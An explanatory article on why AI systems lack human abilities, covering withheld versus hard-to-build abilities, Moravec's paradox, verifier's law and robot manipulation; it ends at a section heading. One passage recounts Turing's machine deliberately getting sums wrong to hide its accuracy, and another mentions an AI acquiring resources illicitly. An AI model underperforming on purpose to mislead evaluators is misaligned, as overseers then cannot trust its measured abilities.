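# Human abilities that are hard to build into machines and abilities that can be withheld by design

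## Five reasons a machine may lack a human ability

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems lack some human abilities because nobody has worked out how to build them, and others because their makers left them out or nobody ever wanted them in a machine. This distinction matters when judging how close AI has come to human beings, and it is nearly as old as the field. The British mathematician Alan Turing drew it in passing in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which.

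Turing called one group of objections "arguments from various disabilities". A critic making this kind of argument grants that machines can do many things but insists that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought critics seldom supported such claims and were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, nearly all of them ugly and useful for only one purpose. He attributed many of those machines' limits to their small memories. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare.

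Turing allowed that somebody might make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but wrote that "any attempt to make one do so would be idiotic". Earlier in the paper, he noted that no engineer or chemist claimed to be able to make a material indistinguishable from human skin, and said that even if one could, there would be little point in dressing a thinking machine in it. Artificial skin was therefore missing in 1950 for two reasons, but Turing cared only that it would serve little purpose. His test used typed messages, which excluded looks and touch. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

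Turing's remarks distinguish what a machine cannot do from what is not worth making it do. Engineering, product design and law have since added other reasons a machine may lack an ability, and most of them fall into five categories.

| Kind of absence | Definition | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-build ability | Developers want it and have seriously tried to produce it, without reliable success | Loading laundry in an unfamiliar home | A technical advance |
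| Unbuilt ability | It is probably feasible, but nobody has had reason to build it | Enjoying strawberries and cream | A reason to pay for it |
| Withheld ability | Developers could produce it or switch it on, but deliberately leave it out or block it | Acting without approval | A decision by the developer or operator |
| Reserved task | Law or custom allows only a human to perform it | Jury service | A change in law or custom |
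| Unelicited ability | The system has it but does not show it under the test in use | A skill that appears only after better prompting | A better test |

Loading laundry counts as hard to build because many people want a machine that can do it. Making coffee is a better-known example. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a test in which a robot enters an average American house and works out how to make a cup of coffee, including finding the machine, the coffee and the right buttons. Ben Goertzel and colleagues suggested the test in 2012, after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak had predicted that nobody would ever build such a robot. Loading laundry poses the same problem, but the robot must also handle limp cloth. Machines that beat grandmasters at chess still struggle with household chores, which is an instance of Moravec's paradox,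 the observation that what people find easy is often hard to engineer.

Which abilities are hard to build into machines changes over time. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Machines later overtook the best players without reaching that core. Developers can also get a machine to do a task without giving it the ability a person would use. Google's early driverless cars, as MIRI points out, relied on precise maps of almost every road and parking lot in the country, whereas a person can drive around an unfamiliar town without them.

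Enjoying strawberries is a weaker example of an ability that nobody has bothered to build than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* supports Turing up to a point. It accepts that an intelligent creature from elsewhere in the universe should perhaps be able to enjoy something, but finds it "unduly chauvinistic" to demand that it enjoy what humans enjoy. Better artificial sensors might one day help a machine enjoy strawberries. They would not answer a critic who means that machines cannot enjoy anything, because such machines would lack feeling itself, and it is far from clear that anyone knows how to build that. Turing thought that many of the disability arguments were disguised arguments about consciousness. He also granted that the missing pleasure makes friendliness between people and machines more difficult, so the lack of an ability that nobody bothers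 to build may hold back one that people do want.

Industry already has working examples of withheld abilities. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe two AI agents, programs that plan and take actions towards a goal, at ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. They rate each system on two five-step scales, one for what it can do and one for what it may do. The first system finds and repairs gaps in the data from drilling sensors. It can plan and finish such a job from a stated goal, which puts it at level four, but the company runs it at level three, where a human supervisor approves consequential actions, because a bad repair can corrupt other data systems downstream. The second helps engineers who go through some 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of level three but operates at level two, where it may only advise, because nobody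 can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

Zheng and colleagues call such a gap "a deliberate governance choice". That is fair, but the choice depends partly on the machines' weaknesses. In the data system, each component agent reasons in chains of only three or four steps because language models are less reliable over longer ones. In the oil-field system, the engineers stay in charge partly because interpreting the evidence correctly takes tacit knowledge and engineering judgement. So the company withholds the ability to act alone partly because dependable judgement is still hard to build. Many other abilities are probably withheld for the same kind of reason. Turing's paper gives a purer case of withholding, in which a machine playing his game would deliberately get sums wrong because accuracy would give it away.

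Engineering alone could not make a machine a juror, because the law would also have to accept it. The example comes from surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022. The surveys' definition of advanced machine intelligence appears on a page by AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, which later updated the page. Respondents were told to ignore aspects of a task for which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a juror. This excludes acceptance but not the skills a juror needs. Custom can have the same effect as law, as when some diners prefer a human waiter.

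An unelicited ability is one that the testers missed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how large such misses can be. A scaffold is the program around an AI model that gives it instructions and tools and controls when it plans and acts. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as web research and reading files, with three attempts planned for each question. Changing the scaffold shifted the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions by 28 percentage points when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shifted by about 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained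 the most from scaffolds that plan first.

Part of the 28 points may reflect different tools rather than hidden skill, because the simplest scaffold differed from the other two in its tools as well as its instructions. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, a statement about what a model can do that doesn't say how the testers drew it out "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". It is also a mistake to assume that a poor score always hides an ability, since calling an ability "unelicited" is a guess until someone draws it out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point that weak testing creates uncertainty but does not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

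### Capability, tendency, affordance and permission

To explain why a machine lacks an ability, one has to ask what it can do, what it tends to do, what it is equipped to do, and what its operators permit it to do. Most of these distinctions already appear in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires companies to consider a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to make things up), and its affordances (the means of acting that it has). The code also counts both access to tools and the degree of human oversight as affordances. This grouping is convenient for a list of risks, but it blurs the difference between lacking a tool and needing approval to use it.

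Capability and tendency differ even in their mathematics. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard formula of test theory, in which the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the task, and a the sharpness of the change from failure to success. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A tendency such as caution can hurt in both directions, so they multiply two of these curves:

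P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the least and the most of it that the task tolerates, and A scales the peak to 1. The graph rises to a peak and then falls. If u goes to infinity, so that no amount is too much, this formula reduces to the first one.

One example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. An overly cautious system takes the $10, and an overly risk-seeking one takes the chance of $500. Both choose badly, even though both may be able to calculate the averages. In tests on six families of language models, measurements of tendency and capability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

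Turing gave a simple example of a missing affordance. He proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and teaching it, and remarked that without legs it could not go out and fill the coal scuttle. The machine would fail at this task because of its body, so the failure would not be evidence about its mind. Turing was not much worried about the limitation, because he thought Helen Keller's education had shown that teaching can succeed wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

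Permission also varies independently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as something developers choose. They imagine an agent whose model, tools and assignment stay the same across five levels of autonomy. The assignment is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. At the middle level, the agent plans and carries out the research, consulting the user along the way. At the highest, the user only watches. An agent with fewer tools can even have more permission, as when one with only a calculator runs all day unsupervised while one with a browser and a code editor stops to ask before it acts.

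A developer can withhold an ability by leaving material out of the training, training the model to decline, denying it a tool, or requiring approval. The result looks the same to an onlooker, but restoring the ability takes very different steps in each case. ExxonMobil could let its data agent act alone by changing its rules, though Zheng and colleagues say the company is not prepared to do so. A model that never acquired a skill would have to learn it first.

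### What "human-level" asks for

These differences are directly relevant to "human-level AI", a phrase common in forecasts. AI Impacts defines it as AI that can reproduce roughly everything a human can do, then discusses what the definition leaves open, including which human characteristics count. Economically valuable skills usually count, but looking like a human usually does not. Some discussions consider only the ability to do AI research.

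Cost is another reason. A machine that reproduced one person's behaviour for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level in a sense, but no employer would want it. AI Impacts distinguishes human-level at any cost, which matters for how people would respond to such a machine or whether it might acquire resources illicitly, from human-level at human cost, which matters for jobs and economic growth. Whether a machine counts as human-level also depends on how closely it must match human performance. Machines that gave slightly worse but far cheaper haircuts could put every hairdresser out of work and still be below human level by a strict definition.

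Suppose a machine equalled people at everything except loading laundry, enjoying strawberries, acting without approval, sitting on a jury, and one skill that its testers had failed to draw out. Few people would consider its inability to enjoy strawberries a shortcoming. Jury service would not count under the wording of the expert surveys, which ask respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption". The machine needs approval because its owner requires it. The owner could drop that requirement without any new research, so a forecaster who watched only the pace of research would not see the change coming. The machine already matches people at the undiscovered skill, but nobody knows it. Loading laundry is the one item that still requires technical progress, and it counts only if the definition includes physical work.

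The reason a machine lacks an ability can affect how long the lack lasts. A firm whose agent may not act alone has to pay somebody to approve its actions this year, whatever the reason for the rule. But the reason matters for next year's wage bill, because a rule can change much faster than a research problem can be solved. Even a real technical gap may protect jobs less than it seems to. AI Impacts expects the first machine that matches people at every skill to be far better than them at many, and warns that predictions about human-level AI may start to come true before any machine strictly qualifies. For example, office workers could lose their jobs to a system that still cannot load a washing machine.

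## How to tell whether an ability is hard to build

A machine's failure at a task is weak evidence that the task is hard to automate. Its makers may have blocked the ability or never wanted it, and the failure would look the same. Better evidence comes from finding out who has tried to build the ability, and how. Four questions cover most of this:

1. Does anyone with enough money and skill want the ability?
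2. Have they tried to produce it at scale?
3. Did they fail even with the best available tools, training and prompting?
4. Do independent developers fail in the same way?

Four yes answers indicate that an ability is hard to build. A no to the first question suggests that the ability is either unbuilt, such as Turing's example of enjoying strawberries, or withheld, such as the freedom to act alone, which ExxonMobil denies its data agent. A no to the second question leaves open whether the ability is hard to build. If better prompting brings out the ability at the third step, the machine already had it and earlier prompts had not elicited it. If one developer fails where a rival succeeds, the first developer's methods or policies are probably the obstacle.

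In mid-2026, the answers to the four questions were yes for long office jobs on a computer. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 such jobs, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one of them, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF tutorial, picking the right amount out of messy receipts, reacting to an email that arrives halfway through, and noticing an inconsistency that only the user can clear up. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents for this kind of work, so they clearly want the ability and are trying to produce it. At its highest thinking setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the jobs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 13%, and three Chinese models finished less than 5% each. The agents failed in similar ways. They could click and write code well enough, but they lost track of facts that the instructions did not state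 outright or that changed along the way.

The third question covers equipment as well as prompting, and a simple way to check the equipment is to have a person use it. For *RoboWits* (2026), a set of puzzles for a simulated robot, three people steered the robot by remote control, with two minutes for each attempt. They solved all 60 puzzles they tried. This shows that the robot's body is adequate for those puzzles, so a program that fails at them lacks the skill.

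The fourth question can mislead if every large developer trains its models to decline the same request, since the models will then all fail in the same way because of policy. Reading the failures as well as counting them helps, because a refusal usually looks different from a failed attempt.

### Moravec's paradox

Answering the four questions requires a history of attempts, but investors and students choosing a career want to know in advance which abilities will be hard to build. The best-known rule of thumb is Moravec's paradox, named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) quotes this claim in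 *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their pure reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely. Twenty years later, his university had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but the best robotic system for finding and moving ordinary chess pieces was complex and unreliable.

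Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, humans and their ancestors depended on seeing and moving to survive, so large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for it. Nobody admires these skills because everybody has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in absolute terms people are not very good at it. Moravec roughly estimated that in 1991 an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable in perception, movement and common sense.

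Hans Moravec attributed much of the gap between robots and people to a lack of computing power. By comparing the human retina with computer vision programs that did similar work, he estimated that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion operations per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled expecting a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. Chips have since passed that speed, but robots still struggle with household chores, so something else must be missing.

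### Erdil's calculation

A more recent version of the argument tries to identify what is missing. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written when Ege Erdil worked at the research group Epoch AI, starts by estimating the brain's computing power. The brain has about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. Treating each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation gives

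10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second,

which is similar to one H100, a chip that many AI companies use. A person lives for about a billion (10⁹) seconds before the age of 30, so "training" a brain takes

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

The leading AI models passed the middle of that range around 2023, according to *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025).

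This counts only what a person learns in one lifetime, and a critic could object that evolution did most of the training beforehand. Erdil replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. Storing the strength of 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, while he puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes. (Two bits for each of its three billion base pairs would make 750 megabytes, which is still far too small.) The genome can therefore specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, but not the individual connections. So evolution is more like searching for a good training method than like training.

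Erdil attributes any difference in performance between two systems to computing power, data or algorithms. Current AI systems match or beat the brain on computing power and learn from far more data. If their algorithms were equally good, he argues, they would already be superhuman, so the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks. He expects these to be tasks that animals have performed for a very long time and where being better strongly helped an animal survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too new, and basic communication is old, but being good at it gave an animal little advantage when others were bad at it.

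The argument is weakest in how it accounts for data. Text is abundant, but there is no comparable store of recorded touch and muscular effort, so robots may lack training data as well as good algorithms. Erdil also has to assume that evolution had better designs left to find. His evidence for this is partly that AI does badly at some tasks, which is what he is trying to explain, and he concedes that the evidence is not decisive.

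In 2025 he estimated the chance that developers would find the missing algorithms by 2030. Physical limits mean that evolution cannot have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations to find the brain's algorithms, while AI developers had used at most about 10³⁰ in total. That leaves a gap of 15 powers of ten. He expected the developers' total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the 15. If the number of operations needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten in the gap, the chance of reaching it is 3/15, or 20%. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, then argued that the real chance of human-level AI by 2030 was higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal likelihood, which is mostly a result of not knowing how many operations are needed.

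### The gap between the median and the best

Directly measuring how much natural selection has improved a skill is hard, so Erdil suggests using the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training as a proxy. Strong selection leaves people much alike. We wouldn't expect one person's metabolism to be ten times as efficient as another's for genetic reasons, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. A wide gap therefore suggests that evolution has hardly optimised the skill and that machines will take it over early. Erdil thinks this is also why the paradox is surprising. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best outdo the rest, so they think chess is harder than language and language harder than muscle control, but the order is reversed for machines.

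In December 2024 he predicted that four kinds of work would be partly or fully automated earlier than others: the abstract side of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no manual skill, and parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later.

He was right about mathematics within two years. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-generated results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of them but had no doubt that some uses would follow once people understood the ideas. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had made with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes a comment by the AI-risk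 writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035 a week before the release. Days after the release, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved a 1979 conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic problems, within hours of each other, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The larger question behind that conjecture, P versus NP, remains open.

The other predictions are harder to check. XLANG Lab did not blame its agents' failures on poor coding, which fits the prediction for software but is weak evidence. There is no agreed way to score novels or management. For management, Erdil expected AI to raise productivity while people kept the jobs, partly for social and legal reasons.

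*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied Erdil's reasoning to the whole American labour market. Three AI models rated about 19,000 work tasks from 0 to 2 on four features: how much human performance varies, how much training data exists, how much the task depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and how large an algorithmic advantage the brain has. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. These results match Erdil's predictions but do not test them, because the instructions to the models already contained the theory.

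### Narayanan's reply

Success in mathematics does not prove the evolutionary explanation right. In January 2026 Narayanan rejected both the explanation and the paradox. He argued that reasoning may be recent but builds on everything animal brains learned earlier, and that there may be no separate skill of "abstract" reasoning that a machine could learn without the rest. The programs that impressed Moravec did tasks such as stacking blocks in closed worlds with fixed rules, and similar programs failed outside those worlds because they lacked common sense.

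He also objected that nobody had tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. People who cite it take their examples from tasks that are easy only for people, such as playing soccer, and tasks that are easy only for machines, such as searching the web. They overlook tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices, because AI researchers find those uninteresting.

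Considering only tasks on which people and machines differ can create a misleading pattern. Suppose there were 100 tasks in each of four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Across all 400, knowing that people find a task easy would not help predict whether machines do. If someone discards the first two groups as uninteresting, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

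Two studies have compared what is hard for people with what is hard for AI models on narrower sets of tasks. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that, on most sets of test questions, human measures of difficulty had little or no positive correlation with how hard the questions were for models. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) used 100 puzzles from several families and measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Within a family, puzzles that were harder for people also tended to be harder for models, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all the puzzles together, however, the correlation was negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and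 easier than average for people. The overall correlation might well have been positive with a different set of families.

How hard a task is for people therefore seems to be a fair guide to how hard it is for machines when comparing tasks of the same kind, but not when comparing different kinds. Even within one kind there are large exceptions. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on the items that more people got right, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items for which all three human judgments were wrong.

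XLANG Lab's results partly support each side. Jobs that would take a person more than two hours were usually hard for the agents too (76.3%), contrary to the popular version of the paradox. But only 11.1% of the jobs that would take a person less than half an hour were easy for the agents, and 44.4% were hard. Many of these required close timing or a visual check, such as closing a moving pop-up window, which is the kind of task Moravec meant.

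The puzzle study is also relevant to the fourth question in the test. Puzzles that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.88. When companies train similar networks on similar data, their models may share a weakness that a different method would not have, so these correlations are weaker evidence that an ability is hard to build than they appear.

### The role of feedback

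Narayanan suggests that the limits on machine reasoning may come from a lack of verifiers, meaning ways to check an answer quickly and accurately. A program can play millions of chess games and get each result immediately, but there is no equally quick way to check which of millions of legal arguments are good.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this idea into the rule that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Checking a finished sudoku is trivial, but testing a new diet takes years, even though proposing one takes only a sentence. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon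 Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, similarly asks to what extent an AI can practise a task, which requires being able to start again, make many attempts and get a score.

This would explain many of Moravec's examples without appealing to evolution. A program can restart a chess game instantly, but when a robot drops a plate, someone has to clean up before it can try again. Wei thinks AI has advanced much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because attempts can be repeated more quickly there.

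Developers can also make a task easier to verify. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that the proofs were hard to verify without expert review. Alpöge instead released his proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so no one had to understand the proof before it could be verified. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

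Narayanan also claimed that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". By the end of 2026 this was no longer true of much of mathematics. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Riemann proof took months of expert guidance, but most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof also drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so its domain was not narrow.

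But his explanation has held up better than his claim, because mathematics has the best verifiers of any science. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists two physics results from the same ten days in November: a "candidate" framework for quantum gravity and a "proposed" definition of the Standard Model of particle physics. No program can certify these results the way Lean certified the proof. Law and medicine also lack such a checker. People still decide which mathematical questions matter, and Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, thinks no machine can take over that task.

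Mathematics fits both explanations, so we would need other tasks to test which is right. Novels would be one test, because Erdil's proxy predicts early automation while Wei's rule predicts slow progress, since people don't agree on what makes a novel good. Walking would be another. It is an ancient skill, so Erdil's proxy predicts late automation, but a simulator can score it easily, so Wei's rule predicts faster progress.

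### Difficulty has a date

Object recognition in images shows how quickly a judgement that an ability is hard to build can become outdated. In 1991 the answer to all four questions would have been yes. Industry and research laboratories wanted machines that could see, they had been trying for about 25 years, and one method after another had failed. Moravec listed neural networks among the fads of the 1980s that produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems.

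Around 2012, neural networks made machines much better at recognising objects. Narayanan points out that most of the underlying ideas existed before *Mind Children* appeared. Researchers lacked the graphics chips to run large networks, and hardly anyone had thought of using such chips for AI. The 1991 verdict was therefore correct, but it would have been a bad forecast for 2015. People no longer cite object recognition as an example of Moravec's paradox, and Narayanan warns against taking comfort from the difficulty of robotics, where a breakthrough could also come at any time.

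Predictions based on what AI can already do have often failed in this way. Erdil gives the example of a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do, without mentioning programming, mathematics or image generation. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers would do well where a programmer could write rules for every contingency and where success was easy to measure. They were wrong about the rules, since nobody writes out the rules that a language model follows. Measurable success still matters because developers can use it to train the model, a reason Frey and Osborne did not give.

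### Where the test fails

If there is no market for an ability, the test ends at the first question and doesn't show whether the ability is hard to build. For example, it would not have shown that Turing's artificial skin was hard to make as well as unwanted.

Unreported attempts distort the answers to the second and third questions, because companies announce successes more readily than failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal version of its next model, Astra, had solved ten mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each. There had been no major progress on any of them for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The ten solutions would suggest that such problems had become easy if the model had attempted only those ten, but not if it had attempted a thousand.

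Astra was also unreleased, so outsiders who tested only public models were judging by weaker systems than the best in existence. Outsiders can also overestimate secret work. Over Thanksgiving weekend in 2026, rumours spread that Anthropic could quickly factor large numbers and so break much of the world's encryption. According to Quanta Magazine, the real result was an attack on a little-used encryption method, and the attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than the known universe has atoms.

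Finally, a public model may have an ability that nobody has tried to use. After OpenAI's announcement, people gave some of the same problems to models that were already on sale. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a comment saying that two of these models, Sol and Claude Fable, proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat windows. Their task was slightly easier than Astra's, because knowing that a problem has a solution is a hint. Even so, it would have been wrong to say the week before that public models couldn't solve the problem.

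## Where machines still fall short in movement and perception

Robots are already good at getting from one place to another. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that they deliver food in several cities, carry goods around warehouses and inspect underwater pipes. Four-legged robots carry meals to customers in the UK, and a humanoid robot made by the Chinese firm Unitree walked for several hours through snow at −47°C.

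The early success of walking robots fits Wei's rule about quick feedback better than Erdil's evolutionary proxy. Simulated practice also carries over to real robots more reliably for navigation than for handling objects. But a simpler explanation is that small errors rarely matter when a robot is moving around. It can still cross a room if it is 10 centimetres off course, but an error that size would make it miss a glass it was trying to grasp.

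Roboticists call the handling of objects manipulation. Apart from some simple jobs in controlled surroundings, it still mostly works only in the laboratory.

### Why handling objects is hard

A robot that picks something up has to control how hard it presses as well as where its fingers go. A grip that suits a cardboard box would crush a bag of crisps. But controlling force may be less of an obstacle than experts thought. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenge tasks says he expected robots to need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, got its robots to do both with cameras alone by training them on more demonstrations. The designer said he had "wildly underestimated" such robots.

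Cloth is difficult because no short list of numbers can describe the shape of a crumpled towel, whereas six numbers are enough to describe a rigid mug's position and orientation. The Californian robot maker Figure explains in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* that a towel has no fixed geometry to memorise and no single correct place to grasp it. If a finger slips even slightly, the material can bunch up or fall.

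Robots are also short of training data. People usually teach a robot a task by steering it through the task hundreds of times. For *RDT2*, a general-purpose robot model, researchers recorded more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a portable hand-held device. Figure collects recordings of people's ordinary behaviour in a dataset called Index, which grows by about 35 minutes every second, according to Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. At that rate, it would match the RDT2 total in under five hours. But the two kinds of data are not equivalent, because a person's hands differ from a robot's.

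The most serious obstacle is transfer, which means doing a learned task with new objects, in new places or in new variants without retraining. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls this "generalization" and names it as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. Rivière and Denain agree, and warn against assuming transfer unless a company has explicitly shown it. They cite, for example, a Physical Intelligence robot that unlocks a door with a key. The robot turns the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it trained on that lock.

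Long jobs add a problem of arithmetic. If a job has n independent steps and the robot succeeds at each with probability p, its chance of finishing without a mistake is

P = pⁿ.

A robot that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 50 steps without a mistake with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Real chores can be at least that long. A Figure robot performed 61 separate actions to unload and reload a dishwasher in January 2026, according to VnExpress' *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. At 99% per action, it would finish such a job about 54% of the time. To succeed nine times out of ten, it would have to average no more than one mistake in about 580 actions.

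The formula underestimates how often a robot succeeds if it can notice and retry failed steps. If it could detect every failed step and try once more with the same odds, only one step in 10,000 would fail for good, and it would finish 50 steps 99.5% of the time. So being able to recover from mistakes can help more than making fewer of them. But a robot can't retry a step that can't be undone, such as cooking pasta, which is partly why Rivière and Denain consider cooking particularly hard.

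### From the laboratory to the warehouse

Rivière and Denain rated robots on 14 tasks in February 2026. They judged each task by the robot that did it best, excluding scripted or human-operated robots. They sorted the tasks into five stages.

| Stage | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
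| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the lab | Robots have shown most of the skills with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work within a small area or a limited role | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
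| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and have proved their economic value | Picking warehouse items; navigating underwater |

Warehouse picking is the only one of the 11 industrial and household tasks to have reached the last stage. Amazon's robot arm Vulcan handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems are more than 99% reliable. Amazon made the job easier by keeping people out of the robot's zone and having it call for help with items it cannot handle. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that one of Figure's humanoids moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours during a trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina. BMW also made the robot's job easier, by putting up extra barriers and improving the wireless coverage.

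The closest any robot came to assembling furniture was at Berkeley, where one held planks in position for a simple shelf while a person drove all the screws. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

Robots fold laundry more reliably when the items are alike. Robots from the company DYNA folded more than 200,000 very similar towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% were good enough. Physical Intelligence's robots, which fold several kinds of clothing, succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans.

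Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain do not think speed holds them back. A warehouse robot can work 20 hours a day, and few people care how long a robot takes to do the laundry while they are out.

In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced a model that performs a range of trained skills with 99% reliability, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). The same month, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported Stanford University's estimate that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. Both figures can be right because they come from different tests. A robot can be excellent at tasks it has practised and still be of little use in a home, where most tasks are new to it.

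### Chores in unfamiliar rooms

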